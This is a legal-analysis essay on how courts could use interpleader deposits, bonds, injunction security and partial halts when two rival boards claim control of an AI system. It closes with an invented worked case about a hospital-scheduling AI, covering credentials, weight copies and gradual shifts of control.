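A partial halt is often the best answer, and the judge can use the same rule to choose one. Suppose the chance of a $50 million harm is 0.12%, an expected loss of $60,000. A full halt costing $130,000 isn't justified. But if 90% of the expected loss comes from the agent's power to make payments, and stopping payments alone would cost $20,000, the judge should stop them, because this prevents $54,000 of expected harm. Stopping everything else would cost another $110,000 and prevent only $6,000 of expected harm. If an ordinary-course order would prevent the same $54,000 of expected harm for less than $20,000, the judge should use that instead and let payments continue.

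Whether a halt is justified can change within days. The nominee may replace the last stolen password, which removes most of the danger, or customers may run out of ways to cope. A halt should therefore expire after a week or so unless the judge renews it, and at each renewal the side that wants it should have to show that the danger remains. The judge should compare the remaining danger with the loss from another week, and leave out the loss from the initial shutdown because the company has already borne it.

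## Bonds and promises in place of a deposit

Sometimes a halt would do too much harm, and nothing the host could hand over would settle the dispute. The host can then promise to obey the court's eventual order and back that promise with a bond. US interpleader law has allowed this since 1936, when Congress added the bond as an alternative to a deposit.

The Senate committee that reported on the bill expected stakeholders to keep depositing the disputed thing in most cases. But it worried that a rigid deposit rule would sometimes "prevent just relief", such as when two claimants want a life insurer to do different things under one policy. A widow might ask for $100,000 at once, for instance, while a guardian asks for a monthly income for the dead man's son. Until a judge chooses, the insurer doesn't know whether it owes a lump sum or 20 years of payments, so it has nothing definite to deposit.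 It can still promise to do whichever the judge orders.

When two boards give an AI opposite orders, its host is in much the same position as the insurer. The main difference is that the insurer can wait for a ruling, while the AI has to keep answering customers. The bond can cover the time while the case is pending, because section 1335 makes it depend on obeying any "future order or judgment". If the judge issues an ordinary-course order in the first week and the host breaks it, the host risks its bond long before the final ruling.

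Most such bonds involve a surety, usually an insurance company, which guarantees a fixed sum in return for a fee. If the stakeholder disobeys, the court can collect from the surety, which then tries to recover the money from the stakeholder.

### One hundred bank shares

In Kitzer v. Phalen Park State Bank (1967), the Eighth Circuit had to decide whether a stakeholder could rely on a bond when the dispute was over specific property. The Kitzers, a father and son, held the certificates for 100 shares in a Minnesota bank. A realty company and the receiver of an insurance company said the Kitzers had paid nothing for the shares and had received them only to qualify as directors of the bank. The Kitzers had since left the board. The bank, which took no side, sued all the claimants in October 1965 and filed a $2,000 bond, or $20 a share.

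The Kitzers lodged the certificates when the court ordered them to, but argued that the court had no jurisdiction. They said the bank had to deposit the disputed property itself and couldn't, because the Kitzers had it.

Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that a certificate is only evidence of a share. The share itself exists on the company's books, so the bank had custody of the shares even while the Kitzers held the certificates in Illinois, and it could give a bond for them. The Kitzers had lost at trial, and the bank now had to do what its bond had secured, which was to transfer the shares on its records and issue new certificates.

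Judge Matthes dissented. He wrote that if the shares were property in the bank's possession, the bank should have deposited them, because Congress meant the bond for debts and for cases where a deposit was impracticable. Nobody had shown that a deposit was impracticable here. The Senate report partly supports him, since it treats the bond as an answer to occasional difficulties. But he did not explain how a bank would deposit a share without its certificate.

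An AI's host, which keeps the list of who may give the AI orders, is in a similar position to the bank, but the comparison is weaker in two ways. Courts had long treated shares as property, while it is unsettled whether the right to direct an AI is property. A share certificate also has little effect until the company changes its books, whereas anyone with a working login can use it at once. A host that wants to satisfy both the majority and the dissent should deposit with the court whatever it can spare, such as the new owner's login, and offer a bond for the rest.

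### A bond for disputed tokens

The Bitstamp case showed that a court can hold the key to a cryptocurrency account. *Cryptocurrency Exchange Interpleader Action*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel on what is probably the same case, calls it the first known interpleader deposit of cryptocurrency with a federal district court. In a later case, an exchange had to use a bond instead.

*Notestein v. Bittrex, Inc.*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia in March 2022, arose from a dispute over Steem, a currency that rewards people for posting on the blogging site Steemit. In May 2020, a contested change to the network's rules moved tokens from certain users' accounts into a single new account. An unknown person claiming to be a well-meaning hacker then sent 23.6 million of them to the exchange Bittrex, with instructions to return them to their original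 owners. Several owners asked for about 8.75 million tokens back, but the company behind Steemit said the hacker had stolen the tokens and told Bittrex not to return them.

Bittrex first asked to deposit cryptocurrency with the court, but the request failed. Judge Elizabeth Dillon mentioned this in her 2022 opinion without giving the reason. Bittrex then offered a bond of about $3.94 million, the value the owners themselves had put on the disputed tokens, and Dillon accepted it. Bittrex kept the disputed tokens and returned to the company the 14.5 million tokens that nobody else claimed.

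Dillon also discharged Bittrex from the case, although it still had to hand over the disputed tokens when the court told it to. An AI's host could use the same arrangement to get out of a dispute between two boards while keeping its machines running. The owners had sued Bittrex for keeping their property, and Dillon rejected that claim because a stakeholder isn't liable for refusing to choose between rival claimants. A host that had refused orders from both boards would want the same ruling. Dillon also made the owners pay Bittrex's costs for the bond motion.

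One weakness of the bond was that its amount was fixed in dollars, at about 45 cents a token. If the price had tripled, the disputed tokens would have been worth about $11.8 million, and a dishonest exchange could have kept them, forfeited the $3.94 million bond and still gained nearly $8 million. Control of an AI can also become much more valuable in a few months, for example after a successful release, so the judge should be able to raise the bond during the case.

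Bittrex filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in May 2023, about 13 months after Dillon approved the bond. By then, a bare promise from Bittrex would have been worth much less. A surety's guarantee keeps its value if the stakeholder fails, as long as the surety stays solvent.

### How large the bond should be

Section 1335 leaves the size of the bond to the judge, and judges have set very different amounts. Bressler reports a May 2026 case in Alabama, Varadhachary v. Medina, over a brokerage account worth roughly $9 million. The rival claimants did not want the securities sold, because a sale would have triggered taxes, but the court could accept only cash deposits. The judge ordered the brokerage firm to post a $90,000 bond, which is about 1% of the account's value. Bressler says the firm and the claimants had agreed that 5–10% would be enough (about $450,000 to $900,000). Either one of the figures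 is wrong or the judge accepted less than the parties had agreed.

Bressler also points out that the firm could have avoided the problem by adding a claim under Rule 22, which needs no deposit. The firm could have done this because it came from a different state from all the claimants.

In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. Ellison*, decided in August 2024 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, a brokerage firm proposed a $1,000 bond for two retirement accounts worth about $493,000. A dead woman's husband and several other people might claim the accounts. The firm relied partly on *UBS v. Ulrick*, a 2018 case in which an Ohio court accepted a $1 bond for an account worth over $400,000. Chief Judge Elizabeth Wolford gave that order no weight because it contained no reasoning, and noted that some courts require a bond for the largest amount in dispute. She gave Raymond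 James 30 days to deposit the money or justify a bond in detail.

| Case | What the stakeholder kept | Bond | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulrick (2018) | Retirement account, over $400,000 | $1 | Almost nothing |
| Ellison (2024) | Retirement accounts, about $493,000 | $1,000, refused | 0.2% |
| Varadhachary (2026) | Securities, roughly $9 million | $90,000 | 1% |
| Notestein (2022) | Tokens, about $3.94 million | About $3.94 million | 100% |

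Two of the claimants in the Ellison case asked for a third option, with an outside investment firm holding the accounts. Wolford held that this would not satisfy section 1335, which requires a deposit in the registry or a bond. On her reading, a host that gave the owner's login to a private nominee would still need a bond to use that statute. She distinguished Citigroup v. KLCC, a 2007 case in which the property was so volatile and unusual that selling it would have caused large losses. The judge in that case told the parties to propose an order for managing and depositing the property. A running AI is more like that property than like a retirement account.

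In UBS v. Banco Popular (2017), one of the cases Wolford reviewed, a South Carolina court accepted a $10,000 bond, largely because an injunction already restricted what the stakeholder could do. A host could likewise ask the judge to forbid changes to the access list and then argue that a small bond is enough, since breaking the order would also be contempt.

The bond should at least make disobedience a bad bargain:

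bond > gain from disobeying ÷ chance of being caught

Suppose one board secretly offers the host $300,000 to restore its old logins. If the host has a 75% chance of being caught, the bond has to exceed $400,000 to deter it. If the host has lodged copies of the access list and sends the nominee a new one after every change, the chance of being caught might rise to 95%, which would reduce the required bond to about $316,000.

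Bonds of these sizes only deter the host from disobeying. A bond that also compensates the winner has to cover what the winner would lose if the host disobeyed and couldn't pay. For example, losing the customers might cost the winning board $1.2 million. The judge should then start from that amount and reduce it if the host is rich enough to pay without a surety.

### Who could give the bond

When two boards both claim control of an AI, its cloud host is the natural choice to post a bond. The host has assets, will have to carry out the final order, and usually gains little from helping either side. If a surety charged 2% a year, a $400,000 bond would cost $12,000 over 18 months, which the judge could order the claimants to pay.

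A developer could also give a bond, but it might have to be larger and might still not work. A bond works well against a company that would disobey for profit. A developer that expects a government to use its model for mass surveillance may rather lose the bond than obey. Its promise should also cover different acts, such as supplying the next version or not sending out an update, because those may be the only powers it has left.

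An insurer acting as surety would want to know how likely the host or developer is to disobey the court. Insurers have long guaranteed that builders will finish bridges, but they have hardly any experience guaranteeing who will get the logins to an AI, so the insurer might demand collateral for the full amount of the bond. A startup with a frozen bank account could not supply it.

If nobody will guarantee the promise, the host can still make it formally to the judge. In the United States, the usual way is to ask the judge to put the agreed terms into an order, so that breaking them is contempt. The terms should name the people who will carry them out. A judge could enforce "Ana Ruiz will remove any login on Schedule C within two hours of the nominee's request" but could do little with "The company will cooperate with the nominee."

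### Security against a wrongful halt

An interpleader bond protects the claimants from the stakeholder. If one board persuades the judge to halt the AI and then turns out to have been wrong, the company needs protection from that board. Under Federal Rule 65(c), a party that wants a preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order must give security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to pay the costs and damages of any party the order wrongfully restrains.

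The amount of the bond usually limits what the injured party can recover. The Supreme Court said in W. R. Grace v. Rubber Workers (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. In Mead Johnson v. Abbott Laboratories (2000), the Seventh Circuit advised judges to err on the high side. A bond that is too large costs the applicant some extra fees, but one that is too small leaves the other side with a loss it cannot recover.

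That advice can be hard on a board that is in the right but has no access to the company's money. The judge could accept less from such a board if its evidence is strong, though the company would then carry more of the risk.

Rule 65(c) protects only parties to the case, which customers usually are not. In the earlier example, customers bore $90,000 of the $130,000 cost of a 30-day halt because they got worse answers. The company could recover that part only if it had to compensate them. English judges have a better tool, because they normally make the applicant promise to pay for losses that the injunction wrongly causes, and they consider whether the promise should also cover outsiders. An American judge considering a halt could ask the board that wants it to accept a similar condition.

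Who pays for the security matters just as much. If the board that wants the halt buys the bond with the company's money and then loses, the company pays for its own injury. The directors or their backers should therefore buy the bond with their own money. The security should also grow each time the halt is renewed. At 3,000 answers a day and a loss of $1 each, another week costs customers $21,000, so a board asking for another week should put up at least that much more if its promise covers customers' losses.

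None of this helps when the US government asks for the halt, because Rule 65(c) exempts the United States from giving security. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 did not come from a court, so the rule did not apply to it.

### What money cannot secure

If a board publishes model weights or medical records, a $5 million payment from a surety cannot make them private again. A larger bond helps up to a point because it makes the host more careful, but few sureties would guarantee $50 million for a small cloud company. The judge should use an order to prevent irreversible acts, with the bond as a supplement.

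The harm from losing control can be almost as hard to repair. A board that wrongly controls an AI for six months may sign long contracts, drive away the best engineers and retrain the model. The bond would give the winner money, perhaps enough to rebuild, but not the working service it asked to control.

A state may ignore a bond because it can afford to forfeit almost any sum. If it already has the model on its own machines, forfeiting the bond doesn't change what those machines do. A court can collect from a surety in New York, but the surety can't switch off a server on a military base. American officials usually obey American courts, so an order addressed to them is more effective than a bond. Neither is much use against a foreign government that has taken a copy of the model home.

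An AI agent has almost nothing to lose, because it can neither own property nor be held in contempt. Forfeiting a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls punishes only the wallet's owner.

A court may refuse the wallet even if the owner gives permission. Lewis Silkin's *Court rejects cryptocurrency as being too volatile to satisfy order* (2022) describes an English case in which the company Tulip offered Bitcoin as security. Tulip had no bank account, so it said a guarantee from a leading bank was impractical, and converting its digital assets to pounds would have incurred tax. An AI's operator that does all its business in tokens could make the same arguments. The judge, Master Clark, refused the Bitcoin because a fall in its price could have made the security worthless. Tulip had also offered to add more Bitcoin if the price fell, but Clark was not satisfied with the timing of these additions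 or how they would be enforced.

On Ethereum, anyone who helps confirm transactions must lock up at least 32 ether, and they lose part of it if their software signs two conflicting versions of the record. An AI agent's operator could lock up its own money on similar terms and forfeit it if the agent signed a payment order for each of two rival boards. A program could easily detect that breach by comparing the two signatures, but no program can reliably determine whether an agent stayed within "routine business", so a person would have to judge most breaches.

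### Sureties and technical limits

If an AI or its startup has nothing to pledge, someone richer can act as surety and pledge the money for them. A surety also has a reason to watch what happens. It might insist on seeing the access list every week, or refuse to renew the bond until the host removes a former engineer's login. A surety that already holds collateral for the whole sum has less reason to watch, so a judge should prefer one with some of its own money at risk.

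Bringing in another company to hold the security can create another dispute. Orrick InfoBytes' *Bank files interpleader action over $144M in collateral* (2026) describes an Indiana bank that held about $144 million for a lender. The lender had pledged the money to delay a judgment of more than $157 million that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had won against it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the lender's appeal, and the agency told the bank to pay. According to TCPAWorld's *Who Gets It* (2026), the lender's lawyers planned to ask a court to cancel the judgment, and the lender's side had told the bank to hold on to the money. On July 2 the bank, now a stakeholder itself, filed for interpleader and asked to keep the money for the time being.

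A bond for an AI should leave less room for argument about when the surety must pay. For example, it could require payment within ten days of receiving a certified copy of the judge's order, unless a court has suspended that order. The surety would not have to decide whether a later appeal or a letter from one board's lawyers changes its duty to pay.

Technical limits offer protection that money can't, because they can stop an act before it happens. Two such limits are requiring the nominee's signature on large payments and requiring the custodian's renewable permission to run the model. An independent engineer can test both every month by attempting a forbidden payment and letting a permission expire.

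These limits do nothing about old copies of the weights on other machines. They also can't make a host hand over the login at the end of the case or pay customers for a wrongful halt. The bond should cover all three.

A bond and a payment limit work best together because the limit caps the loss the bond has to cover. If the bank limits the agent's payments to $40,000 a day and the nominee checks them at least every three days, a rogue agent can spend no more than $120,000 before someone notices. A surety can price a bond for that amount without knowing much about AI. An agent with no payment limit would be much harder to insure, so the judge should probably fix the limit before setting the bond.

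## A worked case of two rival boards and one AI

This case and its numbers are invented, except where a source is named. A Delaware company runs an AI that schedules staff and sends bills for 40 hospitals. Such work is already common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* found that, among American hospitals using predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

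The company has $12 million in the bank, a model with a terabyte of weights, and credentials that give the AI access to the computer systems of all 40 clients. It earns $2 million a day after running costs. One Monday night, people who say they hold most of the shares sign papers replacing the directors. The old board says some of the signatures are invalid and refuses to leave.

The new board brings a section 225 suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery. This kind of suit resembles interpleader. Cook (2025), in *Nazarian v. Sassouni*, explained that the defendants appear to argue their claims to a disputed thing, and lose those claims if they don't appear. Will (2022), in *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc.*, quoted an earlier ruling's description of the company as "the neutral res" (*res* is Latin for "thing"). But nobody deposits the company with the court, and it keeps doing business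 while the judge decides.

### How long the ruling would take

Suppose both boards expect a ruling in 30 days. That is optimistic, though the National Law Review mentions a case that a judge tried and decided within a month of the complaint. The first Citgo ruling took 38 days without a trial, and the ousted directors conceded the last point only on day 52, according to Willkie (2019). In *Salvatore v. Visenergy, Inc*, Bouchard (2014) considered roughly 60 days from complaint to trial reasonable for this kind of suit.

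Many cases take longer. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc.* (2022) concerned a rocket maker whose directors had split four to four. The ruling came 129 days after one side asked for an interim order. Nazarian took 176 days, although Cook wrote that it was not a difficult or close case. An appeal can add months. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Jimenez v. Palacios* (2020) affirmed the Citgo ruling almost 13 months after the suit began.

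A thirty-day wait therefore suits a dispute that depends on a few signatures. The calculations below use that figure first, then a longer wait.

### Where each item goes

The table applies the five-question test to each item. The prize is what the two boards are fighting over.

| Item | Ends power? | Keeps from both? | Keeps value? | Gives the prize? | Frees holder? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
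| $12 million in cash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as money | Yes | Lodged, except $2 million for wages and suppliers |
| Daily earnings | Yes, once paid in | Yes | Yes | Yes, as money | No, more arrive | Lodged as they come in |
| Logs and contracts | No | No | Yes | No | No | Lodged in part, as copies and hashes |
| Weights | No | No | For some months | No | No | Lodged in part, as an encrypted copy and a signed list of hashes |
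| Owner's login | Mostly, after a reset | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Lodged with the neutral operator |
| Credentials at 40 hospitals | Only if replaced | Yes, if replaced | Not if locked away | Partly | No | Placed under the neutral operator |
| Authority to instruct the AI | No | No | Not if unused | No | No | Placed under the neutral operator |
| Host's duty to carry out the ruling | No | No | Yes | Only if it obeys | No | Secured by bond |

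The neutral operator here is the nominee from the model order, who also runs a password vault. The vault lets the AI log in to a hospital's system without showing anyone the password. The existing staff still do the daily work.

The credentials matter more than the terabyte of weights, because a board can't use its copy of the model to assign nurses to shifts without them, and a board that has them could use other software to enter 40 hospitals' systems. Locking the credentials in a safe would stop the AI from working, so each hospital should instead issue a new credential directly to the vault and cancel the old one.

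Cash is the easiest item to move, so the bank should deal with it early. In Nazarian, a plastic tube maker issued a $6.75 million dividend, nearly all its available cash, two days after shareholders elected a new board. The co-founder who had been running the company deposited his $2.7 million check after the new directors voted to stop payment.

The host needs to post a bond partly because the other penalties are small. Under the Delaware Code's *Powers of Court in elections of directors*, the court can punish disobedient directors and officers for contempt, but the penalty for a disobedient corporation is at most $5,000, which the company in this example earns in less than four minutes. If a board might pay the host $2.4 million to restore its old logins, and the host has an 80% chance of being caught, the bond should exceed $3 million.

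### What the two orders cost

The old board asks for a full halt, and the new board asks for an ordinary-course order. The AI's work is worth $3 million a day to the hospitals. During a halt, spreadsheets, temporary clerks and an older program would replace 60% of that value. The ordinary-course order would cost $50,000 a day in delays, the nominee's fees and extra checks.

| | Full halt | Ordinary-course order |
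|---|---|---|
| Cost over 30 days | 30 × $3 million × 0.4 = $36 million | 30 × $50,000 = $1.5 million |
| Revenue, after running costs, paid into the registry | None | 30 × $2 million = $60 million |

The $3 million a day measures what the work is worth to the hospitals before subtracting what they pay for it, so adding the company's missing $60 million in income to the cost of the halt would count some of the value twice. These figures leave out the damage to unfinished tasks and the cost of restarting.

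A real stoppage offers a rough check on the assumptions. In early 2024, a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, a company that passes hospitals' bills to insurers. *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 106 Florida hospitals expected a combined cash impact of $1.3 billion a month, or about $400,000 per hospital per day. In the invented case, a halt costs only $30,000 per hospital per day after substitutes reduce the loss. A much lower figure is reasonable because much of the Florida money was probably delayed rather than lost.

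The figure for substitutes looks less reliable. In MacKenzie's *Hospitals Report Significant Disruptions in Service Due to Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, 81% of surveyed hospitals found their workarounds only somewhat successful and another 11% found them unsuccessful. The American Hospital Association, which ran the survey, represents hospitals and had reason to stress the damage. Still, if substitutes replaced only 20% of the AI's work, the halt would cost $72 million.

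### How much harm would justify each order

Suppose that letting the AI run without restrictions carries a 1% chance of some irreversible harm, such as one board publishing millions of patients' records. Call the size of that harm *H*. The ordinary-course order cuts the chance to 0.1%, and a full halt cuts it to zero. The expected costs are then:

- unrestricted running: 0.01 × *H*
- ordinary-course order: $1.5 million + 0.001 × *H*
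- full halt: $36 million

The order removes 0.9 percentage points of risk for $1.5 million, so it is worth the cost if *H* exceeds $1.5 million ÷ 0.009, or about $167 million. A full halt removes the last 0.1 points for another $34.5 million, so it is worth the extra cost only if *H* exceeds $34.5 billion.

The old board will probably compare its halt with unrestricted running, because by that comparison the halt is worth its cost once *H* exceeds $3.6 billion. The judge should reject that comparison as long as the ordinary-course order is available, because the order removes most of the same risk at a much lower cost.

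For scale, the WannaCry attack of 2017 locked computers across Britain's National Health Service. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the loss at £92 million ($118 million) and almost 20,000 canceled appointments. The threshold for a full halt is about 290 times that financial loss. By this calculation, a harm the size of WannaCry would not quite justify even the ordinary-course order, though the judge might still want that order to protect $72 million in cash and earnings.

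The thresholds move a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Order pays if *H* exceeds | Full halt pays if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $167 million | $34.5 billion |
| Weak order, leaving a 0.8% chance of harm | $750 million | $4.3 billion |
| More dangerous model: 20% unrestricted, 2% under the order | $8.3 million | $1.7 billion |
| More dangerous model and weak order: 20% and 16% | $37.5 million | $216 million |
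| Substitutes replace 95% of the work | $167 million | $3 billion |
| Ruling takes 129 days, with the same total chance of harm | $717 million | $148 billion |

If the model is dangerous and the order is weak, the break-even point for a halt is a disaster costing less than twice what WannaCry did. The judge should therefore check carefully whether the order will work before relying on it. The judge can find out whether former staff still have working logins, even though nobody can directly measure the difference between 0.1% and 0.8%.

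The last row assumes that a board intent on doing harm would act once, early or late. If instead each extra day added the same amount of danger, the costs and the chance of harm would grow together, and the thresholds would stay close to those in the first row.

The order is weakest at the start, before anyone has replaced the credentials. A three-day halt would cost $3.45 million more than three days under the order. If it avoided a 0.5% chance of harm, it would be worth the extra cost once *H* exceeded $690 million. Blocking only bulk exports of patient records for those three days would cost less than the halt, and the nurses would still get their schedules.

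### The first 48 hours

A board dispute can reach court in less than a day. According to Rocket Lawyer's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Entry of a Status Quo Order* (2025), a committee of the legal services company's directors removed its chief executive at 12:30 p.m. on a Friday. Later that day, he purported to replace two of the committee's members, and a company he controlled sued to confirm the change. The committee's motion for an interim order is dated the following Monday.

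Judges can take longer. In the Aerojet dispute, as Breaking Defense's *Inside the alleged boardroom coup at Aerojet Rocketdyne* (2022) reported, one side asked for a restraining order on February 7 and the judge said on February 15 that she intended to grant it. The people with the money and the logins have to act before then. In the invented case, they act as follows:

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
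|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Both boards | Each tells the staff, the bank and the cloud host that it is in charge |
| 8:15 a.m. | The AI | It keeps assigning shifts and sending ordinary bills, but holds a $900,000 payment that only one board approved |
| 9 a.m. | The host | It freezes the list of people who can change or instruct the AI, and tells both boards in the same email |
| 9:30 a.m. | The bank | It stops all payments except wages and existing suppliers' bills |
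| 11 a.m. | The engineers, with the host watching | They copy the logs, hash the logs and weights, and list every machine that has the model |
| 3 p.m. | The new board | It files the suit and asks for an ordinary-course order |
| 5 p.m. | The host's lawyer | She tells the court that the host takes no side and offers to lodge the owner's login |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Lawyers for both boards | They send a draft order to the bank, the host and several hospitals, asking whether each can do what it requires |
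| 1 p.m. | The judge | She hears both sides by telephone, signs a temporary order and appoints the nominee |
| 2 p.m. | The host | It resets the owner's login, ends every open session and gives the new login to the nominee |
| 3 p.m. | The bank | It sends $10 million to the court registry |
| 3 p.m. to midnight | The hospitals and the nominee | They replace the credentials ten hospitals at a time, starting with those that allow bulk exports of patient records |
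| Thursday, 7 a.m. | The host and its surety | They file the bond |
| 8 a.m. | The nominee | She tests an old login, confirms that it fails and reports to both boards |

The lawyers' questions on Wednesday morning could save days. In Nazarian, one side agreed to give the other view-only access to the company's bank accounts, and the bank confirmed only afterwards that this was impossible. A hospital might likewise explain that it can't change a billing password without informing its insurers.

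This timetable depends on the boards agreeing to most of the draft. If they don't, the judge may need a week, as in Aerojet, and the company could earn another $14 million before she signs anything. The host and the bank would have to keep their freezes in place, knowing that either board might sue them for it.

The order should also stop each board from using the company against the other. Vice Chancellor Will barred both Aerojet factions from using the company's name or resources to support their candidates without the board's approval, but left individuals free to speak for themselves. She refused to make the company pay up to $10 million for each side's campaign, because a court does not break a deadlocked board's tie over how to spend the company's money.

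Similar limits would keep the hospitals from receiving two sets of announcements on the same letterhead. The Aerojet order let a majority of the board approve independent lawyers for the company. Here there are two boards and no majority that both accept, so the judge would have to choose the lawyers.

Company lawyers can do a lot to help one side in a board dispute. *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in the Context of Company Counsel* (2025) describes how a faction at a children's phone company had outside lawyers draft the papers for removing the founder from the board. A seemingly neutral shareholder fronted the effort, and the company paid the bills. About 50.1% of the votes went against the founder, but the judge threw out the result because the material sent to shareholders was false and misleading.

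### If one board keeps a copy of the weights

Suppose an engineer loyal to the old board copied the model on Monday night, before the host froze anything. By Tuesday the weights are on a machine that a sister company rents. The list of machines that the engineers compiled that morning does not include it.

The host's network records may show a terabyte leaving the building, perhaps in small pieces. The sister company may receive a bill for 13 or more large AI chips, about as many as it would need to run the model. Once the hospitals replace their credentials, one of them may see repeated attempts to log in with the canceled password. This last sign is especially useful because the hospital can spot it without the old board's help.

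Missing records can also reveal tampering. In a dispute over a company called Trans-Resources, the court found Arie Genger in contempt of an order not to tamper with the company's records. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Corporate Law Decision* explains that he authorized an employee to overwrite unused disk space, where traces of deleted files remain, at 1 a.m. on the night that outside reviewers finished their work. His opponents identified at least eight documents missing from the company's systems, according to CCBJ's *Preservation Duties May Extend to Unallocated Space on Computer Hard Drives*.

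The nominee can use the same method. Every version of a model should leave a training record, a backup receipt and an entry in the storage bill. If the bill shows six versions and the engineers can produce only five, she should ask what happened to the sixth.

The judge's order must also cover the sister company. In the Numoda case of 2014, Vice Chancellor Noble extended an interim order to assets that one company had moved to a related one in the previous 12 months, and specifically mentioned intellectual property. A similar clause would cover Monday night's copy, and the judge could order the old board to surrender it and name everyone who had access.

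She still couldn't be sure that no other copy existed, and a full halt wouldn't stop a hidden one. The hospitals could do more by refusing any login that didn't come through the nominee's vault. The old board could still sell a hidden copy or build a rival service from it, and the new board would need an injunction and damages to address that.

### If "routine" instructions shift control

The second failure is slower. Nobody steals anything, but managers close to the old board make a series of small requests:

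1. On day 5, they ask for outage alerts to go to a new email address.
2. On day 9, they add a backup administrator in case someone falls ill.
3. On day 13, they have the AI send disputed bills to one of their own managers, for speed.
4. On day 18, they ask hospitals to renew their contracts through a subsidiary that the old board controls.

Each request costs less than $10,000 and sounds routine. But by day 18, the old board hears about problems first, has its own access to the system, settles disputed bills and is collecting the customers' contracts. If the new board wins on day 30, the hospitals may by then be dealing with another company.

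Delaware judges have had to separate routine business from changes of this kind. McCormick (2023), in *Park G.P., Inc. v. CCSB Financial Corp*, let a bank's parent company replace its lawyers because the other side had conceded that hiring lawyers was ordinary business. She did not let it replace most of the bank's directors. By the same reasoning, the staff could change their laptop repair supplier but not move the hospitals' contracts.

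In *Golub CEE Investors, LLC v. GGH-RE Investment Partners*, McCormick (2022) stopped a man from selling a Polish property project through a subsidiary several layers down, because the interim order covered indirect subsidiaries and barred deals worth more than $25,000. She did not hold him in contempt, partly because Polish law complicated the question. An order for the AI should also name the subsidiaries, or the managers will have a similar excuse.

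Speed also matters, because the invented lawsuit lasts only 30 days. In the CCSB case, 41 days passed between the objection and the ruling. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Provides Guidelines On Stantdstill Orders* describes a 2013 decision that favored seven days' notice before an exceptional act, which would take up almost a quarter of the lawsuit. The model order's two business days, followed by a quick decision from the nominee, fit better here.

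The nominee should watch for requests that change who receives information, who can approve things or whom the customers pay. A request's price is little help in spotting these. Each week she should compare the current access list and contracts with those from the first day, since a pattern may be visible only across all the changes together. She can also ask whether the new board could undo each change within a day of winning. It could easily redirect the alerts, but it would need every hospital's agreement to restore the contracts.

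If the changes mostly favor one board, the nominee should reverse those she can and ask the judge to require approval for any further changes. The managers may have had an honest reason for wanting a backup administrator. If so, they should be content with one the nominee chooses.
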